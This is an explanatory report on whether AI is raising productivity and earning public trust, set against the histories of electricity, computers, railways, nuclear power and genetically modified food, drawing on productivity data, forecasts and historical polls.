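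Some of this growth may come from the business cycle, since firms use their workers and equipment more fully when orders pick up. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates this effect and subtracts it from TFP. Its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), updated in August, puts TFP growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026 at 1.1 percent before the adjustment and -0.4 percent after it.

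In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argued that AI was not yet producing a boom. He compared the 1.8 percent growth in output per hour in the last quarter of 2025 with an adjusted figure of 0.2 percent. He calls both labour productivity, but the adjusted series measures total factor productivity, which also excludes the gains from more equipment per worker. Some of the gap between the two figures is therefore due to investment, not the business cycle.

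Nothing in the newer data suggests he was too pessimistic, but the adjusted series is imprecise. It grew at an annual rate of 2.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and shrank at 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Technology does not get worse that quickly, so much of the movement is probably error in estimating how hard people and machines were working.

Longer periods are more informative. The table shows annual percentage growth in the American business sector, from Li (2026), *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*.

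| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Output per hour has grown one percentage point faster since 2023 than in the 18 years before, but total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for only 0.2 points of the difference. Heavier investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment account for about 0.6 points. In the computer boom, TFP was the largest source of growth.

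AI could have contributed to economic growth through investment before making its users more productive. Esposito and Zhang report that private investment in American AI companies rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, and the firms that build data centres have bought huge amounts of equipment. Soto and colleagues find that such spending added noticeably to growth in gross domestic product (GDP) from 2025 to early 2026, although imports of computers offset much of that contribution. Similarly, spending on new power stations would have counted towards GDP while most factories still ran on steam.

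Measurement error may also explain some of the apparent growth in U.S. productivity. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* warns that the records used to correct official job figures leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If the statistics miss some of these workers' hours but include what they produce, output per hour will look too high.

### What part of the growth do economists attribute to AI?

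Carollo and colleagues think AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs also found no clear link between AI and productivity across the whole economy, though it found gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (*Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, 2026).

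If AI were driving national growth, productivity should be growing faster in the industries that use it most. The evidence is mixed. Productivity in the information industry, which includes software and media, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). But Li compared 2024–2025 with 2006–2019 and found that professional services had increased their contribution to national growth, while information, finance and education, all heavy users of AI, had not. Soto and colleagues find faster productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but these industries' trends have changed little over time, so AI may not be the reason.

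*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis study, finds in its main model that AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, San Francisco Fed economists Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) find no strong evidence yet of a lasting change, but say the data were similarly mixed in the mid-1990s, early in the computer boom. The comparison has the selection problem described earlier, because productivity data have also been mixed at many times when no boom followed.

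We can at least use the earlier lags to judge when it would be fair to call AI slow. American productivity growth surged in about 1919, 23 years after the Niagara line, and in about 1995, 18 years after the first mass-market personal computers. If AI took as long from GPT-2, its surge would begin between 2037 and 2042. Counting from the breakthroughs instead gives dates between 2036 and 2052. These dates are not forecasts, but they mean we can learn little from weak results in 2026 about whether AI will take longer than electricity or computers did to raise productivity growth. AI would be faster than both only if it produced a clear and lasting rise in productivity growth by the mid-2030s.

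### The cost of checking

Frey expects AI to bring smaller gains than even the brief computer boom did. He argues that computers and the internet made calculation and access to information faster, and that people could mostly rely on the results. A spreadsheet added numbers correctly, even if someone had entered the wrong ones. Generative AI does the writing or coding itself and can make plausible mistakes, so someone who knows the subject has to check the work, which takes up some of the time saved.

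Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to write a letter. AI drafts it in 5 minutes, and she needs 25 minutes to check and correct it, so she saves half an hour. If the draft cites 20 court cases and she must look up every one, checking may take 70 minutes, so writing the letter herself would have been quicker. In April 2026, lawyers at the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell submitted a court filing with invented citations, and opposing lawyers found the errors.

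Frey's evidence fits this account. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14 percent on average, and by much more for novices. The support work was standardised and therefore easy to check. But experienced programmers working on their own software took about 19 percent longer with AI tools, largely because they spent time writing instructions, waiting, and correcting the results.

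The programmers used tools from early 2025, so the result may already be out of date. Soto and colleagues note that the length of software tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling every several months. More capable models may need less checking, and programmers can automate some of the checking with software tests. The argument about the need for checking is stronger for fields such as law and medicine, where errors are harder to find and someone must take responsibility for them.

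Frey concedes that audit trails, clearer professional standards and better records of where AI's claims come from would make checking easier. These are complementary investments, which suggests that checking may delay the gains more than it limits them. He also warns that if firms hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI writes the first drafts, they may later lack people with the experience to check those drafts.

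More generally, Soto and colleagues argue that savings on single tasks may not add up to national growth because other steps can still limit output. If AI lets a company write code 10 percent faster but the code then waits a month for approval, the company may sell no more software than before. Similarly, group drive saved power in factories whose output still depended on how people moved materials.

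### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

In a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, the economists Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto compared three possibilities for how long any gains from AI might last, which is a separate question from how soon they come.

- *The light bulb* stands for an invention that makes people more productive as it spreads. Once everyone has it, output stays higher, but growth returns to its old rate.
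- *The dynamo* stands for a general-purpose technology, whose effect on growth lasts much longer because it keeps prompting further inventions.
- *The microscope* stands for an invention that makes research itself more productive, and so speeds up discoveries in many fields.

Suppose AI only saves time on existing tasks and eventually raises output per hour by 10 percent. If it takes ten years to spread, it adds about 1 percentage point a year to growth for ten years and nothing after that. If it spreads in five years, it adds about 2 points a year, but for only half as long. Fast adoption is therefore no evidence that the extra growth will last.

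Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. It resembles the dynamo because people use it widely, the models keep improving, and firms are building further products on them, such as coding assistants. Researchers also use it to make discoveries, as they did with the microscope. Baily and colleagues still expect slow progress, because economies have usually taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

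These features don't show how much AI will add to growth. Computers also had the features of a dynamo, yet their productivity boom lasted only about ten years.

### Forecasts from 0.07 points to 15 percent

Most of the cautious forecasts multiply three numbers: how much of the economy's work AI can do, how much of that work firms will use it for, and how much it saves on those tasks. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI could do about 20 percent of work, that firms will find it worth using for 23 percent of that within ten years, and that it will cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent. Together, these assumptions imply that total factor productivity will rise by less than 0.7 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

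In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made the same kind of calculation with higher numbers. They expect AI to add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over the next decade, though the journal's editors, Sharpe, van Ark and Schreyer, give the range as 0.4 to 0.7. The forecasts are closer than they seem, because Acemoglu multiplies three numbers together, and doubling each would make his result eight times as large, or a little over 0.5 points a year.

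We can't tell from adoption surveys which forecast is right, because 45 percent of workers can use AI while it does only a small part of their work. Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD put the gain from the computer boom at up to 1 to 1.5 points a year, so even their highest figure for AI would be smaller. They expect gains from AI to be up to 50 percent smaller in the other G7 economies. They also cite a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast of about 1 point. All of these estimates would be too low if AI greatly speeds up research, which they treat as a possible further gain.

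The AI company Anthropic has published scenarios with much higher growth, which the economist Diane Coyle describes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Anthropic built them by analysing how the use of AI would affect jobs. GDP grows by 2.4 percent a year in the "modest" scenario, 5.4 percent in the "substantial" one and 15.4 percent in the "extreme" one, in which 12 percent of workers are unemployed. These figures are for total growth, so we cannot compare them directly with the OECD's estimate of extra TFP growth. Li puts the American economy's normal growth at about 2 percent a year, so the modest scenario adds about 0.4 percentage points and the extreme one more than 13.

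Coyle objects that such scenarios, like most economic studies of AI, consider what AI can produce and neglect what people will want. Suppose a family spends $100 a year on legal documents, and AI cuts the price by 90 percent. The family might want three times as many, which would cost $30, but it has little use for ten times as many. It spends the other $70 on, say, childcare or restaurant meals, which AI may not make much cheaper. As this happens across the economy, AI's share of spending falls, and growth depends increasingly on work that is hard to speed up. Filippucci and colleagues list the same effect among the risks to their forecast.

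Coyle uses the example of electricity. Generating it makes up only about 2 percent of British GDP, so making it even cheaper would add little to growth. She agrees that the present economy could not exist without electricity, and the 2 percent share does not measure how much poorer people would be without it. Her objection is also compatible with a large one-time gain from AI. It is a much stronger argument against the idea that growth could stay at 15 percent a year, because people would then have to find uses for twice as much output every five years.

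## Did people trust electricity, and what changed their minds?

By 1930 most American homes outside farms had electricity, and few people still feared it as New Yorkers had in 1889, when overhead wires were killing people in the street. But in the early 1930s many Americans strongly distrusted the companies that sold it, even though people were using more electricity than ever. Safer equipment and long familiarity probably explain much of the growing trust in the technology. It is less clear that the reforms of the 1930s restored trust in the companies.

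George Gallup and Elmo Roper began publishing regular opinion polls only in 1935. For earlier years, historians infer trust from newspapers, purchases, court cases, votes and laws, all of which can mislead. Newspapers reported deaths from electric wires but not routine safe use. A family without electricity may have been afraid of it or may have lived too far from a power line. Someone who voted for a city-owned power station may have distrusted the private company or may have wanted lower bills.

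### The wires of 1889

In the 1880s New York's high-voltage lighting wires hung from the same crowded poles as telegraph and telephone wires. On October 11, 1889, a Western Union lineman named John Feeks was working near City Hall on telegraph wires that should have been harmless. One of them had apparently touched a lighting wire elsewhere, and the current killed him. His body hung burning above a lunchtime crowd. According to the History News Network, Mayor Hugh Grant then ordered companies to shut off all arc lights running on high-voltage alternating current and to repair their wires. A New Zealand newspaper printed the story as *Terrible Fate. Lineman Burned to Death by an Electric Current*.

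A few weeks later a telephone wire fell across a streetcar track after touching an electric-light circuit. It burned a horse to death and gave severe shocks to the driver and a police sergeant, according to the Ann Arbor Register's *The Deadly Wires*. Accidents like these were especially frightening because nobody could tell by looking whether a wire was dangerous.

The deaths came during a commercial dispute. Thomas Edison's company sold direct current, which flows one way, at about 110 volts. George Westinghouse's company sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Alternating current had an advantage because a transformer could easily raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for the customer.

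High voltage saves copper and energy. A wire delivers power equal to its voltage times its current, but the power it wastes as heat depends on the square of the current. Delivering 10,000 watts takes 100 amps at 100 volts but only 10 amps at 1,000 volts, so the same wire wastes a hundredth as much. Edison's low-voltage stations could serve customers only within about a mile. Westinghouse's high-voltage lines could reach much further, but a shock from one was far more likely to kill.

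Edison's side therefore had good safety arguments and a strong interest in making them. The day before Feeks died, the New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right* reported that Edison agreed with the mayor that no insulation could make the wires safe. American Heritage's *1889 One Hundred Years Ago* quotes Edison's assistant Alexander Welsh warning that "death lurks overhead" wherever the big white lights burned. Edison's company also helped Harold Brown, an engineer who killed dogs in public to show the dangers of alternating current. Brown's *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison* of October 1889 lists recent deaths across the country. But he blamed some of them on "pulsating" current, which came from direct-current arc-lighting machines, so his list is better evidence that high voltage was dangerous than that alternating current was uniquely dangerous.

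New York State also gave opponents of alternating current an official example of its dangers by replacing hanging with electrocution. The law took effect on January 1, 1889, and was the first of its kind in the world, according to Invention & Technology's *Inventing Electrocution*. Brown obtained Westinghouse generators for the prisons. The first execution, of William Kemmler in August 1890, took two shocks and horrified the witnesses.

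Alternating current won anyway. Westinghouse used it to light the Chicago World's Fair in 1893, and General Electric, formed in 1892 from a merger that included Edison's company, also sold it. Alternating current was cheaper over long distances, and that mattered more to buyers than its association with the electric chair. But fear did change how New York carried its electricity. The lighting companies went to court to protect their wires but lost, and in December 1889 city workers began cutting down the unsafe ones.

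### How electricity became safer

New York State had ordered wires underground in its largest cities in 1884, but most companies had ignored the law. In March 1888 a blizzard killed more than 200 people in New York City and left poles and wires in danger of falling, according to Urban Archive's *New Street looking toward Wall Street, Blizzard of 1888*. After Feeks's death the city enforced the law more strictly. Underground pipes protected power cables from wind and ice and kept them away from telegraph wires and passers-by.

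Buried cables could still be dangerous. In January 1915 two of them short-circuited under Broadway, and their burning insulation filled the subway with smoke at rush hour. More than 2,500 people were trapped, hundreds were hurt and one died, according to The Bowery Boys' *The Horror Underground* (2015). Streetcar companies could not bury the wires that their cars touched, so in 1890 one company in Utica, New York, planned to stretch guard wires about a foot above its power line to catch falling telephone wires. The company explained the plan to curious residents in a newspaper report, reprinted in Mohawk Valley Museums' *This day in Mohawk Valley history*.

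The main danger inside buildings was fire. New York's fire insurers issued wiring rules in the early 1880s. If a building failed inspection, they could refuse to cover it or charge its owner more. This gave owners a financial reason to wire safely even where no law required it.

The rules covered the thickness of wires, their insulation and the use of fuses. If a fault quadruples the current in a wire, the wire produces 16 times as much heat and can set fire to the wall around it. A fuse is a short piece of metal that melts at a lower current than the wire can safely carry, so it cuts off the supply before the wire overheats.

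By the mid-1890s American insurers and engineers had produced several conflicting sets of rules, so a fitting could pass in one city and fail in another. Their organisations agreed on a single National Electrical Code in 1897, and many cities later made it law.

Inspectors still could not take apart every switch and lamp holder. William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected wiring at the Chicago fair, opened a testing laboratory in 1894 with money from insurers. It became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. Its engineers tested samples of products and published lists of the products that passed. Manufacturers later put the laboratory's label on their goods. A buyer who knew nothing about insulation could then rely on the label, and therefore on the engineers who did the testing.

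We cannot tell how many lives each of these measures saved, because the federal government did not collect death records from every state until 1933 and the number of people using electricity was rising quickly. If 100 people a year die when a million homes have electricity and 200 die when 20 million do, deaths have doubled but the risk per home has fallen by 90 percent.

### How people got used to electricity at home

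The historian David Nye studied newspapers, novels, paintings and everyday speech from 1880 to 1940 for his book *Electrifying America*. He argues that ordinary people gave electricity its meaning as they made it part of their streets, factories, homes and farms. Most of them saw it outside, in streetcars, signs, fairs and amusement parks, long before they had it indoors. In BackStory's *Electric Feel*, Nye says people felt hope and fear at the same time, so they could marvel at the lights even when the wires had recently killed someone.

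The encyclopedia article *Electrification, Household* says that consumers at first considered electricity "unnatural" and that its promoters used advertising to change their minds. It also says that utilities were slow to invest in supplying homes, partly because many of them sold gas as well. Few homes had electricity in 1900, probably more because of cost and supply than fear.

The alternatives were dangerous too. Gas could leak, poison people or explode, and a knocked-over kerosene lamp could burn down a house. So people only had to believe that electricity was safer or more convenient than what they had, not that it was completely safe. Eventually some valued it very highly. One Tennessee farmer said that the greatest thing on earth was to have the love of God in your heart, and the next greatest was to have electricity in your home.

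### Regulated monopolies

A household that trusted electricity usually had only one company to buy it from. Two sets of wires down the same street cost nearly twice as much as one, so competing companies tended to merge or fail. Americans disagreed about whether cities should own these monopolies or states should regulate private ones.

Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary and the head of Chicago's main power company, supported state regulation from the 1890s. According to Reason (1986), a libertarian magazine, he thought state commissions would protect monopolies while giving an appearance of popular control, and he advised the industry to win over the public by stressing the commissions' power to fix rates. Reformers also wanted commissions, partly to take decisions away from corrupt city politicians. New York and Wisconsin set up strong commissions in 1907, and most states followed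 within about ten years.

A commission typically set prices so that a company could collect:

Allowed revenue = running costs + (rate of return × value of the plant)

Suppose a company has a plant worth $10 million, spends $1.3 million a year on running it, and is allowed to earn 7 percent a year on the plant's value. It can collect $2 million a year, or 5 cents for each of the 40 million kilowatt-hours it sells. Customers who accept this price are trusting the commission to check the company's costs and the value of its plant.

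The public closely followed the debate over whether cities or private companies should own power plants. Nye notes in *Public Relations as Covert Political Communication* that by 1906 the Brooklyn Public Library had compiled a list of more than 75 books on the subject. Supporters of city ownership argued that a private monopoly could in effect tax every citizen and would bribe officials to protect itself, while a city plant would answer to voters and use its profits to cut rates or taxes. Opponents replied that politicians would give jobs to their friends and underpay good managers, and that voters would demand rates too low to pay for new equipment. Both arguments were plausible, so people mostly argued from examples of cities where power had become cheaper or more expensive. Some cities built their own plants, but private companies supplied most of the country.

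### Insull's pyramid

In the 1920s, holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, bought much of the industry. They helped pay for the regional networks that made power cheaper, but they let a few people control huge systems with very little of their own money.

Suppose a power company has a plant worth $100 million. It raised $50 million from bonds, $25 million from non-voting preferred shares, and $25 million from voting shares. A holding company can control it by buying half of the voting shares for $12.5 million. If the holding company raises that money in the same proportions, half of its own voting shares cost about $1.6 million. A second holding company that buys those shares can be controlled for about $200,000, and a third one above it for about $24,000.

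This structure was fragile because each company had to pay its bondholders and preferred shareholders first. If the bonds pay 5 percent, the preferred shares pay 6 percent and the plant earns $6 million a year, $2 million is left for the voting shares, and the first holding company receives half of it. If the plant's earnings fall by a quarter, the holding company receives only $250,000 and cannot pay the $312,500 in interest it owes on its own bonds, even though the plant is still profitable.

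Insull's system collapsed in April 1932, and many small investors lost their savings. The Federal Trade Commission's *Annual Report* for 1933 lists several investment companies placed on top of his main holding company, mostly to keep control in his family. All were in receivership by then. After the crash, TIME wrote that the public saw the power business as the "prime bad boy" of American industry. Juries eventually acquitted Insull of fraud and other charges.

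The holding companies had also weakened the state commissions. The commissions regulated power companies, but usually not the holding companies above them, which sold them management and engineering services. The Federal Trade Commission found that in some cases the profits on these services ranged from 50 to over 300 percent of their cost. Suppose the running costs in the earlier example include $100,000 for engineering. If the holding company charges $300,000 for the same work, allowed revenue rises to $2.2 million and customers pay 5.5 cents instead of 5. A commission could check that the power company had paid the bill, but it often couldn't check how much the work had cost the holding company.

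Holding companies claimed to offer expert management, cheaper finance and bulk purchasing. The commission replied that some large independent companies and city systems had done well without them. It concluded that holding companies had so far done the public more harm than good.

### The campaign in newspapers and schools

The Senate had ordered this inquiry in 1928 and also asked the commission to find out how the industry tried to influence public opinion. Much of the evidence concerned the National Electric Light Association, the private companies' trade body. According to Nye, its staff and its members' publicity committees sent newspapers ready-made articles and editorials against public ownership, usually without revealing who had paid for them. Some papers printed as much as half of what they received. In one year, 52 newspapers in Louisiana and Mississippi printed more than 4,500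 column inches of this material.

In New England and Missouri, more than a tenth of this material consisted of editorials and letters from prominent citizens. Publicity staff had written many of the letters, which local people then signed. Nye argues that hiding the source made the message more persuasive, because readers gave more weight to a neighbour with no apparent stake than to an advertisement. The association also spread false statistics that made city-owned plants look worse than private ones.

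The industry also had school and university textbooks rewritten and paid sympathetic professors, according to research by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway summarised in DeSmog's *How the Electric Utilities Industry Created One of the ‘Largest’ Propaganda Campaigns* (2023). The National Education Association, which represented teachers, appointed a committee of ten to investigate, according to TIME's *Education*. TIME's *The Press* reported that a newspaper publisher went to Washington to make a statement to the commission after a senator accused him of taking "Power-Trust money."

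The commission found that local utilities had spent more than $25 million on publicity and advertising in 1927. That figure includes ordinary advertising, so it does not show how much the hidden campaign cost. Nobody can measure the campaign's effect on opinion, because there were no regular polls at the time. Once the inquiry had exposed the campaign, people had good reason to doubt even honest claims by the power companies.

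### The reforms of 1933 to 1936

Franklin Roosevelt set out his policy on electric power in a speech in Portland, Oregon, during the 1932 election campaign. Common Dreams' *Defending the Public From Greed* (2013) describes the speech as one of the clearest accounts of how government and private business should relate. Roosevelt accepted that private companies would supply most power, but he wanted them to open their accounts and wanted communities to keep the right to supply themselves, as a "birch rod" for companies that behaved badly.

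Congress and the president then changed the industry in several ways:

- *The Tennessee Valley Authority (1933)* was a federal body that built dams and sold their power, mainly through city-owned systems and cooperatives. Roosevelt wanted its low rates to serve as a yardstick for judging private ones. Private companies objected that it borrowed cheaply, paid less tax and could charge part of the cost of its dams to flood control.
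- *The Public Utility Holding Company Act (1935)* made holding companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, a new federal regulator. It allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above an operating company and required most groups to shrink to a single connected system. A companion law put wholesale power sales between states under federal control.
- *The Rural Electrification Administration (1935, made permanent in 1936)* lent money for farm lines, mostly to cooperatives. Their customers owned them and elected their boards, with one vote each.

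The industry fiercely fought the holding company act. TIME's *Business* (1935) reported that a 178-page bill, which opponents called a "death sentence", had arrived in the House of Representatives. A Senate committee later found that companies had paid for thousands of telegrams to Congress, some signed with the names of people who had never agreed to send one.

### The earliest polls

Fortune (1938) dates its first survey, which Roper ran, to July 1935. *Mr. Dooley and Mr. Gallup* (Cushman 2002) collects the results of this and other polls from the period. The table adds later polls by Gallup and the Opinion Research Corporation.

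| Date and pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| July 1936, Fortune | Public ownership of electric light | 55.6 percent in favour |
| June 1939, Fortune | Should the federal government produce and sell electric power? | All of it, 19.7 percent; some, 24.3; none, 41.9 |
| May 1940, Fortune | Should the next administration work toward government ownership of public utilities? | 35 percent of those with an opinion in favour |
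| August 1940, Gallup | Should the government own the electric companies? | 32 percent yes, 49 no |
| September 1945, Gallup | Should the government own electric power companies? | 38 percent yes, 39 no |
| June 1946, Opinion Research Corporation | Government ownership of electric power companies | 34 percent for, 58 against |

The questions asked in 1936 and 1940 differed, which may explain some of the apparent sharp fall in support. "Public ownership" includes a city power plant, while "government ownership" may suggest control from Washington. Cushman points out that people who opposed federal control did not necessarily oppose all public ownership.

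Answers to a single survey are easier to compare. In June 1939, 44 percent of respondents wanted the federal government to produce at least some electric power, but only about 30 percent wanted it to own any of the telephone and telegraph systems. Fortune's *How much government do Americans want* (1939) suggested that the difference reflected a "vigorous pre-New Deal distrust of the power companies". The Tennessee Valley Authority had also shown people that the government could sell electricity, so distrust may not explain the whole difference.

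In the same survey, 55.5 percent of people with an opinion wanted federal regulation of utility rates. But over 60 percent of them also wanted the government to produce at least some power, and Fortune inferred that regulation was their second choice. Critics on the left had already given up on regulation. The League for Industrial Democracy's *America's Struggle for Electric Power* (1935), a socialist pamphlet, has a chapter called "Breakdown of Regulation".

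Early pollsters also tended to interview too few poor people, which was one reason Gallup underestimated Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by 6.9 points. Richer people were more opposed to government power production, so the polls may have understated support for it. None of these polls directly measured whether people trusted their power company or thought electricity was safe.

### Britain's city-owned supply

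Britain had similar accidents but a different system of ownership. In 1881 a labourer died after touching a wire that supplied Lord Salisbury's electric lights at Hatfield House. Engineers and insurers published wiring rules in 1882. That year Parliament also passed a law that let local councils supply electricity themselves or buy out private companies after a fixed period. By the 1920s councils sold more than half of the public supply, and in 1947 Parliament nationalised the whole industry.

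Many British households could therefore vote out the people who ran their electricity supply, but only about a third of British homes had electricity in 1931, compared with 85 percent of American homes outside farms in 1930. Small local systems kept British power expensive, and some councils wanted to protect the gasworks they owned. The comparison suggests that cost and supply affected adoption more than public control did, but it does not show which country's households trusted their suppliers more.

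### Did trust follow benefits, safety, price or accountability?

The evidence shows most clearly that electricity's benefits alone did not make people trust its suppliers. The average American household customer used more electricity in 1932 than in 1929, so the scandals did not turn people against the technology. Yet by 1936 a majority in Fortune's survey wanted public ownership of electric light.

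The effect of safety is harder to isolate. Most homes got electricity after the national code of 1897, but in the same decades current became cheaper, bulbs improved and power lines reached more streets. Historians could compare cities that enforced the code early with similar cities that enforced it later, much as Fiszbein and colleagues compared counties near hydroelectric dams with those further away. That comparison would still measure purchases, which are only indirect evidence of trust.

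Some of the distrust of power companies in the early 1930s may have come from anger about bills that people could no longer afford, rather than from Insull or the propaganda. Household electricity rates fell by about an eighth between 1929 and 1933, but consumer prices in general fell by about a quarter, so electricity became more expensive relative to other goods just as many families lost their incomes.

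The case for accountability depends mainly on what happened after the reforms. Gallup found slightly more support for government ownership in 1945 than in 1940, with opinion almost evenly divided, whereas support should have stayed low if the reforms had restored trust. Opposition then jumped from 39 to 58 percent in nine months, without any comparable reform. These figures are weak evidence about trust in the companies, because a different pollster asked the later question in different words and attitudes to government may have changed after the war. Rates also fell steadily in the late 1930s, which makes it hard to separate the effect of stricter rules from that of cheaper power. The rural cooperatives do not help either, because they brought many farm families their first electricity, affordable loans and a vote on how the supplier was run, all at about the same time.

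## Do new technologies earn public trust in time, and is AI doing so?

New technologies do not always earn public trust with time. Railways and household electricity partly fit the common view that the public fears every new technology at first and that the fear fades with use. Nuclear power does not fit it, because most Americans supported nuclear power before its accidents. Genetically modified food does not fit it either, because most Europeans still opposed it more than a decade after it arrived. AI is not earning trust in the United States so far. About half of adults there now use chatbots, but the share who think AI does more harm than good was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023.

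### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, once supplied up to half of an English farm labourer's winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. From 1830 to 1832, farm workers and village craftsmen took part in more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting and machine-breaking. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone, before the army put the riots down.

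Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a known machine and 13.6 percent of the others. But farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so the economists also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only on wheat farms, and heavy English clay was bad for wheat. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, although they had not been noticeably calmer before then.

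By this method, each extra recorded machine led to more than six riots, compared with about 0.4 in the direct comparison. The higher figure exaggerates the effect of a single machine because the records omitted most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but a machine had been advertised in only 36 of them. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, each actual machine would account for about 0.7 riots.

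The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns, where labourers could not easily find other work. The rioters understood the machine well enough, but they objected to losing their winter pay, which more experience of the machine would not have restored. Voth told the American Economic Association that societies need welfare systems so that people "don't lose out too much" from new technology.

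An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that the use of new technology and the number of patents grew more slowly for decades in areas where people had rioted. This finding is not in the published article's conclusions, so it is less well supported than the link between machines and riots.

### Railways became safer after people were already using them

A locomotive killed the politician William Huskisson on the opening day of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in September 1830. The line still carried more than 400,000 passengers in its first full year. Parliament appointed railway inspectors in 1840, but for decades they could do little more than recommend safer equipment, and many companies put off paying for it.

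In June 1889 part of a crowded excursion train rolled backwards down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit the train behind it. Eighty people died. Within three months Parliament required passenger trains to have brakes that would stop the carriages automatically if they separated, and required signalling that kept trains a safe distance apart. In 1901 no passenger died in a train accident in the United Kingdom, although passengers made more than a billion journeys.

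Ticket sales show that people were willing to rely on trains long before the law made them safer, though they may not have trusted the companies. The 1889 law suggests that Parliament did not trust them. As with electricity, safety improved while prices fell and the network grew, so we cannot tell how much the rules added to public confidence.

### Nuclear power lost trust and regained some of it

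A Harris poll in 1975 found 63 percent of Americans in favour of building more nuclear power plants and 19 percent against. In 1976, 45 percent told Gallup they would object to a plant within five miles of their home. That share rose to 60 percent in April 1979, just after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and to about 70 percent in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union.

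Changes in public support for nuclear energy did not always coincide with later accidents. Gallup also asks whether people favour nuclear energy as one source of the country's electricity. In March 2011, just before the Fukushima accident in Japan, 57 percent did, and the same share did a year later. Support fell to 44 percent in 2016, although there had been no new accident, and reached 61 percent in 2025. Much of the trust returned, but this took more than 40 years after the Three Mile Island accident.

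Nuclear power stalled for economic reasons as well as because of public distrust. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only about a dozen from 1975 to 1978, before the first of these accidents, because building costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected.

### Genetically modified food spread without much trust

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, and now use them for more than 90 percent of their corn, cotton and soybeans. Federal rules did not require labels until 2022, so shoppers ate genetically modified food whether or not they trusted it. In a 2018 Pew survey, 49 percent of Americans thought such food was worse for their health than other food, up from 39 percent two years earlier. But in 2014, 88 percent of the members of a large American scientific association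 considered it safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public.

The first genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef it had called safe. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004, and it later required labels. In its 2010 survey, 61 percent of Europeans disagreed that the development of genetically modified food should be encouraged.

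Americans ate far more genetically modified food than Europeans did, but many Americans distrusted it too. The main difference was whether shoppers could avoid it. The first modified crops also did little for shoppers, because they were designed mainly to help farmers control weeds and insects.

### Who resists, and which technologies people forget

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), the Harvard scholar Calestous Juma argued that people oppose new technologies because they expect to lose income, status or a way of life, and seldom just because the technology is new. He expected the most conflict where a few people would gain and many would bear the risks. Powerful groups can resist too, as American dairy farmers did when they secured a federal tax on margarine in 1886 that lasted until 1950. If Juma is right, proof that a technology is safe will not satisfy people who expect to lose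 their livelihoods to it.

Most of Juma's cases, including coffee, the printing press, tractors, refrigeration and recorded music, are technologies that people eventually accepted. Popular accounts are even more selective. The Strategy Unit's *We’ve Been Here Before* (2026), a blog post about fears of AI, mentions writing, the printing press, the telegraph, the telephone and the word processor. Such lists have the same selection problem as histories of productivity, because they leave out technologies that people rejected, such as hydrogen-filled passenger airships, as well as those that people wrongly trusted for decades, such as asbestos and leaded petrol.

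Trust can also fall as people gain experience with a technology. The economist Krugman cites a 1999 Pew survey in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* that found Americans extremely positive about computers and technology. In 2015, 71 percent said technology companies had a positive effect on the country. That goodwill was gone by 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Optimists argue instead that technology has improved people's lives. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, presents history as reassurance for people worried about AI. *I love AI and why you should too* (Asia Times, 2025) gives a fuller argument. It acknowledges that industry caused pollution and that nuclear technology produced terrible weapons, but suggests that few people would wish such inventions away. It predicts that institutions will adapt so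 that the harms shrink and the benefits grow.

The long-run gains from cotton machinery and electricity support the optimists. But asking people today which inventions they would give up leaves out the handloom weavers and threshers who suffered because of some of those inventions. Institutions also needed pressure to adapt. British railway companies fitted better brakes because Parliament forced them to after a disaster. A technology can also improve lives without winning trust, as electricity did while Americans distrusted the power companies.

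### What Americans say about AI

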